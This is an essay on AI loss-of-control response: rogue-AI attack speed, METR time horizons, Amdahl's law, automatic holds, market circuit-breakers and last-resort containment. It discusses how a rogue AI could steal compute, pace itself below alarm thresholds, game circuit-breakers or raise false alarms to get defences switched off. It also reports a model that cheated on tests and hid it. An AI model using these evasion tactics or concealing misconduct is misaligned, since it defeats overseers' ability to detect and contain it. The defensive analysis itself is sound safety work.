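It was also unusually well suited to AI. The agents could work on different files at the same time, many existing tests could check the result, and nobody outside the company had to reply or deliver anything. An attack on somebody else's computers has few of these advantages.

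### What a 16-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, METR expects it to succeed half of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. People often mistake the horizon for the time the model itself takes.

Agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If "several" means four, a 16-hour task takes the agent four hours. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer steps, since they look up less and can often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

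The time horizons of the best models are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the true value could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the tasks on which it had cheated. METR (2026) also found that using other reasonable curves lowers the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent.

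*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

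Ordinary work may be harder for AI than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (his adjusted estimate) and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that projections from METR's benchmark are more than 30 times too high.

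Failures delay an attacker only slightly if it can recognise them and try again. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts needs an average of 1.25 attempts per step, so it takes a quarter longer than if every attempt worked. If it can't tell when a step has failed, it gets through ten steps correctly only 11 per cent of the time. An attacker can easily check whether a stolen password works, but it is much harder to know whether a message has made an employee suspicious.

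### The steps that don't speed up

A longer horizon lets an AI take over more of an operation, while faster generation shortens the parts it has taken over. How much time this saves overall depends on the rest. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect. If 80 per cent of a ten-day operation becomes fifty times as fast, those eight days shrink to less than four hours. But the other two days remain, so the whole operation takes about 2.2 days, or about 4.6 times as fast as before.

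| Share of the ten days that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5.5 days | 5.1 days | 5 days |
| 80 per cent | 2.8 days | 2.2 days | 2 days |
| 99 per cent | 26 h | 7 h | 2.6 h |
| 99.99 per cent | 24 h | 4.8 h | 16 min |

The whole operation can take less than a minute only if the steps that don't speed up take less than a minute in total, however fast the AI is. The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, so an AI that does other work while it waits for a payment loses less time than the formula predicts.

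To test a model, for example, METR runs it about 1,000 times, which should take roughly a day. But METR says the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

METR also studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By the company's index, its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. If both numbers were right and AI caused all of the faster improvement, p in the formula would be about 52 per cent, meaning that AI was speeding up only about half of the work. This estimate is very rough, because the index doesn't measure working hours and METR considered the polls very weak evidence.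 METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that forecast.

### Going round the slow steps

Some steps in an attack resist acceleration because something other than the AI sets their pace. But an AI might choose a plan that avoids them:

| Slow step | What sets the pace | How an AI might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a large model | The network link | Use a model that is already on the other computer |
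| Payments and identity checks | Banks and their staff | Steal computer time instead of renting it |
| Deliveries of equipment | Transport | Take over machines that are already running |
| Replies from people | Sleep, work and hesitation | Ask a thousand people at once, or deal with other machines |
| Experiments and infections | Chemistry and biology | Choose a harm that needs neither, such as a blackout |

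Defenders can therefore rely on a slow step only if every practical route includes one. Businesses can also remove slow steps for ordinary commercial reasons. A bank that lets an AI check documents may approve a new customer in seconds, even at three in the morning, which is convenient for honest customers but also for a rogue AI.

Avoiding a slow step usually has a drawback. Stealing computing power is more likely to set off an alarm than renting it, and a model already on the other computer may be less capable. Physical work is harder to avoid, and models have been much worse at it. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controls robots substantially better than its predecessors.

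### A few times faster may be enough

An attack doesn't have to take seconds to be too fast for people. If an analyst needs an hour to decide, it only has to be over within the hour. Some of the windows in recent incidents were not much longer than that:

| What the defender wants to prevent | W | Speed-up that cuts W to an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of OpenAI's secrets after the alert of 19 July | 2 h 40 min | 2.7 times |
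| The end of a database extraction like GTG-1002's | 2 to 6 h | 2 to 6 times |
| Administrator-level access at Hugging Face after the first command | About 8 h | 8 times |
| Theft of 1 TB over a 10 Mbit/s link | 9 days | None, because the link sets the pace |
| An epidemic growing from a thousand cases to a million | About a month | None, because infection sets the pace |

Speed-ups of two to eight times are quite plausible in the first three rows, because those attacks took place entirely on computers. Most of the agents' thousands of actions at Hugging Face led nowhere, so a more skilful agent could have finished sooner by making fewer mistakes, even at the same generation speed.

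It is reasonable to fear that faster AI would leave people less time to respond to network intrusions, where hours could become minutes. There is much less reason to fear this for an operation that has to move a lot of data over a slow connection, wait for a delivery or grow a virus.

### Speed and concealment

A fast attack is often easier to notice. Many alarms count events. For example, a system may lock an account after several wrong passwords within a few minutes, but an intruder who tries one password an hour never reaches that limit. A slow intruder gives defenders more time (T is longer), but the first usable warning may come much later (S is longer), so W may not grow.

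The Hugging Face attack involved 17,613 recorded actions in under five days. Suppose an alarm had gone off whenever one source took more than ten suspicious actions in an hour. A single intruder would have needed 73 days to take that many actions without setting it off.

Going slowly has its own risk, because someone may find the intruder by chance on any day. Let the expected number of alarms in an operation that lasts T days be

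aT + c/T

where a is the daily risk of chance discovery and c measures how much attention haste attracts. The sum is smallest when T = √(c/a). With a = 0.01 and c = 4, the best pace for the intruder is 20 days. If alarms occur independently, it then has a 67 per cent chance of setting off none. If it does everything in one day the chance is 2 per cent, and if it takes 200 days it is 13 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why an attacker that wants to stay hidden might not go as fast as it can.

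Evidence from real intrusions loosely fits this. Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all intrusions, and spies have good reason to be quiet. But ransomware groups reveal themselves when they demand payment, so part of the difference is unrelated to how fast or noisily each group moved.

The trade-off does not hold in several situations. An attacker with many copies can divide the work, and 100 sources that each take ten actions an hour would complete the 17,613 actions in under 18 hours. Acting fast also adds little risk if nobody responds to the alarm, as at Capita, or if the damage is complete before anyone can respond, as with Slammer. An attacker can also prepare slowly and strike quickly, so that most of its suspicious behaviour is spread over months.

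Fast activity may also stop looking unusual. Ten requests a second from an employee's account used to be good evidence that the employee was not typing them. If the employee now has an AI agent that works at that speed all day, the same traffic may no longer be a sign that anything is wrong.

Current models don't always hide their misbehaviour well. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same set-up, and The Decoder reports that it also tried to hide what it had done. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since more serious misbehaviour would probably be noticeable too. But METR also warned that if later models appear to behave much better, they may have learned to avoid detection.

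### Can AI keep people in time?

Defenders can use fast models too. An AI can read every alert as it arrives, group related alerts, and write a short briefing for the person deciding how to respond. Hugging Face's investigators estimated that an AI did days of their work in hours. Defenders may even have faster models than a rogue AI, because they can pay for good hardware openly, while a rogue AI is limited to what it can rent or steal.

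The bottleneck formula applies to defenders too. Suppose an analyst spends 55 minutes finding and reading the evidence and five minutes judging it. If AI makes the first part fifty times as fast, the whole decision takes about six minutes. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Six minutes is soon enough to stop the average intruder but much too slow to stop the fastest.

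On the optimistic view, this keeps people in charge of most decisions, because the delays in past incidents came mainly from unread alerts and absent colleagues. Better models seem to save their users time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with one of two models, assigned at random, to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The pilot covered only one task, and that task had a clear measure of success, which a confusing security alert often lacks.

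On the pessimistic view, the five minutes of judgement would become a formality. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary can't easily see what it left out. If the AI's recommendations are right 99 times out of 100, checking each one seems a waste of time, and the analyst may approve the wrong one as quickly as the others. In 2003, an American Patriot battery's computer classified the British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down largely because of the computer's mistake.

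Both views can be right about different decisions. Sumner could not have read all million new lines of code, which would take 2,000 hours at 500 lines an hour, or roughly a working year. He read samples of the output, and he also had a set of tests with a million separate checks that did not depend on the new code. People can supervise very fast work if they have an independent way of finding its mistakes. A briefing about a possible rogue AI is harder to check, especially if the AI that writes it is another copy of the suspect model or relies on records the suspect could have changed.

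A briefing can also correct a mistake that speed alone would not. OpenAI's staff misjudged the 27 June alert, but they might have stopped the run if they had read in a summary that colleagues had seen an agent reach the internet a month earlier.

Companies can test whether their analysts are still judging for themselves. Some airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons among the real bags to check that screeners are paying attention. A company could similarly send its security team an occasional briefing that recommends the wrong action, in a drill where approving it does no harm, and count how often anyone objects.

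## What should be stopped automatically, and what should wait for people?

Some decisions have to be made before anyone has time to read a briefing. Whether a machine should make them depends on how little time there is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### What a mistake costs

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm added by waiting for a person to decide, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. On average, it is better to act at once if

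p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, put differently, if p is more than C ÷ (C + H). The cost of a justified action doesn't appear, because people would take the same action later anyway.

H covers only the harm that waiting adds. If a theft takes nine days and an analyst needs an hour to stop it, H is close to zero however valuable the file is, so there is little reason to automate the decision.

Suppose a mistaken stop on 19 July 2026 would have cost OpenAI $10,000, and letting its agents read the company's secrets while waiting for a person to respond added $1 million of harm. With these invented figures, the threshold for p is about 1 per cent, so an automatic stop would be worthwhile even if 98 of every 100 such alarms were false.

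Real cases can be much rarer than that. Suppose a company runs 10 million AI sessions a day and its detector raises one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, or 100 a day. If one session a year goes rogue and the detector always catches it, there are 36,500 false alarms for each real one. H then has to be more than 36,500 times C.

A brief suspension can meet that condition. If each one costs the user $10 in lost time, suspending is worthwhile whenever a real case would do more than $365,000 of extra harm before a person looked at it. Checking all 100 daily alarms, at five minutes each, takes a little over eight hours of work.

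The same detector would be useless for deciding when to shut down a national network, because it would shut the network down by mistake 100 times a day. Even if each mistaken shutdown cost only $1 billion, H would have to exceed $36.5 trillion to justify using the detector, which is more than the American economy produces in a year.

To raise only one false alarm in ten years, the detector could wrongly flag only one session in 36.5 billion, and nobody could test that in a reasonable time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below one in N, a tester needs about 3N trials without an error. For this detector, the test would mean watching every session for 30 years.

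Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would then be wrong about the same session only once in 10 billion sessions, or roughly once every three years. But their mistakes are likely to coincide, because a security specialist who tests a company's defences with permission looks like an intruder to almost any detector.

Shutting down the network at every alarm would not work well, even though the rule seems to support it if H includes human extinction, which can make the left side as large as anyone likes. People would disconnect the trigger after the first few days. A long shutdown can also kill people, so C includes deaths as well as money.

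### A hold that people can lift

A temporary hold keeps C small because people can reverse it soon. If a mistaken hold does c of harm per hour and a person reviews it after t hours, C is c × t. With a review after five minutes, users lose 500 minutes in total to the 100 false alarms in the example. If all 100 had to wait 60 hours over a weekend, users would lose 6,000 hours. Automatic holds therefore do less harm when reviewers are quick, and a company with nobody on duty at night benefits less from them.

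Some systems are also hard to pause safely. Suspending a program that is writing text is harmless, but suspending an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and an agent steering a vehicle needs somewhere safe to stop. Engineers have to work out how to pause each system before they connect the automatic stop.

They also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that automatic circuit-breakers for AI should leave systems disconnected if the circuit-breaker has been compromised. A hold on a suspected rogue AI should probably also last until a person lifts it, since otherwise the AI would only have to wait for it to expire.

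### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets have used automatic pauses for decades. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program had started selling 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

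High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began to sell them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. For a minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded the contracts among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

At 2:45:28 on May 6, 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the two regulators' final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). In slides from that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

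We can't be sure the pause caused the recovery, because prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. But the big seller's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery didn't happen because that selling stopped. That makes it more likely that the pause helped, by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another.

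The pause covered only the E-Mini. Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing from the market in individual shares, and some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said differences in rules between exchanges had made the disruption worse. Similarly, a hold that stops a rogue AI's agents at one cloud company would not stop any of its agents running at another.

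In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had sold early because they feared a halt would trap them. A rogue AI that knew the limit might likewise rush to finish before reaching it, or stay just below it.

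### Forty-five minutes without a stop

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had no effective automatic stop on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an old program that no longer tracked whether it had filled them, so it kept buying and selling. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $400 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

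Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. When staff did respond, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way. Within a week, Knight needed outside investors to rescue it.

A limit that halted trading after a $20 million loss would have stopped the program in about two minutes, without anyone having to understand the fault. If the halt had been a mistake, the firm would have lost a few minutes of business. The cost rule clearly justified an automatic halt. The staff's first repair also shows that a human decision isn't always better than a crude limit.

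### When the defence does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise a new kind of attack. A fault in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start normally, so people had to repair them one by one.

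This was a software fault, but a false alarm caused a similar failure in April 2010. After an update, antivirus software from McAfee, another security company, mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and automatically removed it, disabling computers in offices and hospitals.

In the earlier example, the 100 daily false alarms each affected a different session. But if millions of computers run the same defence, one mistake can affect all of them at once, and the average rate of false alarms doesn't measure that risk. A company can reduce the risk by trying each update on a few machines first. It can also limit how many machines the defence may isolate in an hour without a person's approval. That limit would make the defence useless against a worm as fast as Slammer, so somebody has to decide whether a fast worm or a widespread false alarm is the greater danger.

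Attackers can also trigger a defence deliberately. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. If a firewall automatically blocks the source of suspicious traffic, an attacker may be able to get a customer blocked by forging that customer's address. The more drastic the automatic response, the more useful it is to an attacker. If a national network disconnected itself whenever it detected a rogue AI, an attacker could take it down just by imitating one.

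A rogue AI could also raise false alarms until people lost patience and switched the response off. So p depends on attackers' behavior as well as on the detector, and it may fall once attackers learn what an alarm triggers.

Automatic systems can also escalate against each other, as Paul Scharre feared when he warned of a "flash war". A harmless example occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 per cent, until one copy was on sale for $23.7 million. Either seller could have prevented this by setting a maximum price.

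Two network defences would escalate in the same way if each answered an attack with a slightly stronger one. If each reply were 1.5 times as strong as the last and one came every second, the attacks would be more than 3,000 times as strong after 20 seconds. A defence that only closes its owner's connections can at most close all of them, and it gives the other side's program much less to retaliate against. American rules for supervised automatic weapons make a somewhat similar exception for local defence.

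### Last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or is likely to, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The power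 grid is more exposed, so people might lose electricity and communications while many of the AI's computers survived. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Governments could try to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, withdraw the routes between large networks, or physically disconnect cables and exchange points. Vermeer considers the directory the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But many computers keep copies of the directory's entries, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI,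 and people would still have to find its copies without using the internet.

The last option is to release other programs against the AI. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find its copies and delete them. A program under tight human control might be too weak to stop the rogue AI, and one with more freedom might go rogue itself. Either kind could at least run on whole data centres. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them.

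He concludes that existing measures are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention and advance planning more important. He calls the analysis preliminary. Measures that several countries prepared together might work better than the ones he studied.

Automating such measures would gain little time. Vermeer expects that most name lookups would not fail until about a day after the central servers go down. An hour for a government to decide would be about 4 per cent of the total delay.

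A brief hold also doesn't work on this scale. Gruetzemacher points out that if people relax containment before they have removed the threat, hidden copies can start running again. A suspended session can be released after five minutes if nothing in its record looks suspicious, but a country might have to stay disconnected while people searched its computers, so C would be enormous even if the first order was meant to be temporary.

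### Accident or adversary?

Gruetzemacher would match the response to the type of incident. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are quick to reset. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each needing approval at a higher level than the last. People would keep each step in force until they had verified that the AI was contained.

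When the first alarm goes off, people usually don't know whether they are dealing with an accident or a rogue AI. Hugging Face needed a week and OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had broken in. It seems better to start with the same small hold in both cases and decide who may lift it after investigating. A duty engineer could restart a system after an accident, while restarting a suspected rogue AI might require approval from two people who had not been working with it.

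Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe step, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do so much harm. He allows an exception if the AI has already made people unable to carry out containment themselves. He also suggests that there may need to be a protocol for shutting down by default when nobody can reach the people in charge.

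That exception is risky. Storms, power cuts and faulty software disrupt communications fairly often, whereas no rogue AI has yet cut off a government. If a loss of contact set off the shutdown, ordinary breakdowns would cause nearly every shutdown, and each one would cut off services that were still working. It would be safer to name several deputies in different places who can give the order, and to provide them with phones or radios that don't depend on the internet.

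### Decisions people can prepare

Before an incident, companies and governments can write the order, decide who may give it, check that it is legal and rehearse carrying it out. During the incident, they then only have to judge whether the conditions for giving it are met.

They have not yet agreed on those conditions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND's European branch, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers define who escalates a problem to whom and practise the process regularly. It also calls for fast containment measures, because containment may fail if an AI gains control of a lot of resources before anyone detects it.

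Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sort incidents by severity in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and may be very costly to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that American agencies use to identify national events. They worry that without such distinctions officials may raise alarms over minor incidents and make people sceptical of serious ones.

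These categories help decide who should be involved, but early signs are more practical because a duty officer can't wait to see how much damage an incident does before choosing a category. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings up to level 5. Level 2 may involve a few isolated incidents in real use, while level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence that an AI is strategically hiding something, and measurable harm. A developer could decide now that a level 2 warning brings in extra reviewers and that a level 4 warning allows a duty officer to suspend the model without asking anybody.

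Stix and colleagues also recommend giving each AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. This reduces H in the cost rule. If an agent that sorts invoices can't send money, people have more time to find out why it tried. But Stix and colleagues expect companies to loosen such limits as AI becomes more useful, and they want emergency plans that are easy to carry out when that happens.

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. For a hospital's scheduling assistant, the plan might list which tasks staff would do by hand and which older program would take over. Without a plan, managers may put a suspect system back into use because they can't do without it.

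Governments can prepare in the same way. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that officials negotiate or draft before a crisis. Its example is a Montreal Protocol amendment on a group of refrigerant gases, which was fully drafted years before it became politically possible. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on the emergency-management system that China has developed since the early 2000s, instead of creating a new one for AI.

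In RAND's four exercises about an attack by rogue AI agents, the players learned who was responsible only after about a week of game time. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems, but said the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to make one. Much of that plan would be useful whoever the attacker was, so officials could begin restoring hospitals and water supplies before they agreed on who was responsible.

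### What developers pause now

OpenAI already combines automatic holds with human decisions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on one task for a very long time. During limited use inside the company, staff noticed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed and paused access to the model. They restored limited access after adding safeguards, one of which can pause a single session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue.

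The less disruptive decision, about a single session, is automated, while staff make the more disruptive decision about the whole model. This division roughly matches the cost rule. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

When a model oversteps in an ordinary way, the user is a sensible person to ask, because they know what they wanted done. If the model may have gone rogue, the company's security staff should decide instead, because the user probably wants the task finished and has no training in investigating intrusions.

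### How far should the authority go?

| Action | Speed needed | Can people undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one AI session | Seconds to minutes | Yes, within minutes | A delayed task | A machine, with a quick human review |
| Block an unusually large transfer of data | Seconds | Yes | Someone has to restart it | A machine |
| Isolate one computer | Minutes | Usually | One person can't work | A machine, up to a set number per hour |
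| Stop every copy of a model inside the company | Minutes to hours | Yes | Lost research time | One duty officer, without further approval |
| Suspend a model for all customers | About an hour | Yes, but their work stops | Many businesses lose a service | Senior staff on call, under a prepared plan |
| Delete a model or wipe its computers | Rarely urgent after a hold | No | Permanent loss, including of evidence | People, after an investigation |
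| Interfere with somebody else's computers | Hours to days | Sometimes | Harm to bystanders, retaliation | The owner, a court or a government |
| Shut down a national network | Hours | Only in part | Possibly many deaths | The head of government, under a prepared plan |

People who favour delegating more decisions in advance would give machines more of the middle rows. Attacks are getting faster, and an automatic stop works at night and can't be persuaded by an AI not to act. A rogue AI might also jam the communications that people need to give an order. Gruetzemacher adds that strong, credible containment could deter an AI from trying to take over by making it less sure of success.

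However, a rogue AI would have reason to seize a machine with the authority to stop everything, because it could use that machine to disable the defenders. There may also be less need for such a machine than its supporters think. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* says loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." A gradual start would give people time to decide, though supporters of automatic responses can fairly reply that they are worried about the sudden phase that follows.

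The disagreement over whether a company should automatically stop every copy of a model is partly factual, and the company can investigate it safely. It can run the automatic trigger for a year without connecting it to anything, and count how many false alarms it would have raised. A year with none would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about three a year. A developer could tolerate three mistaken stops of one model in a year, but no country would accept that many mistaken shutdowns of its national network.
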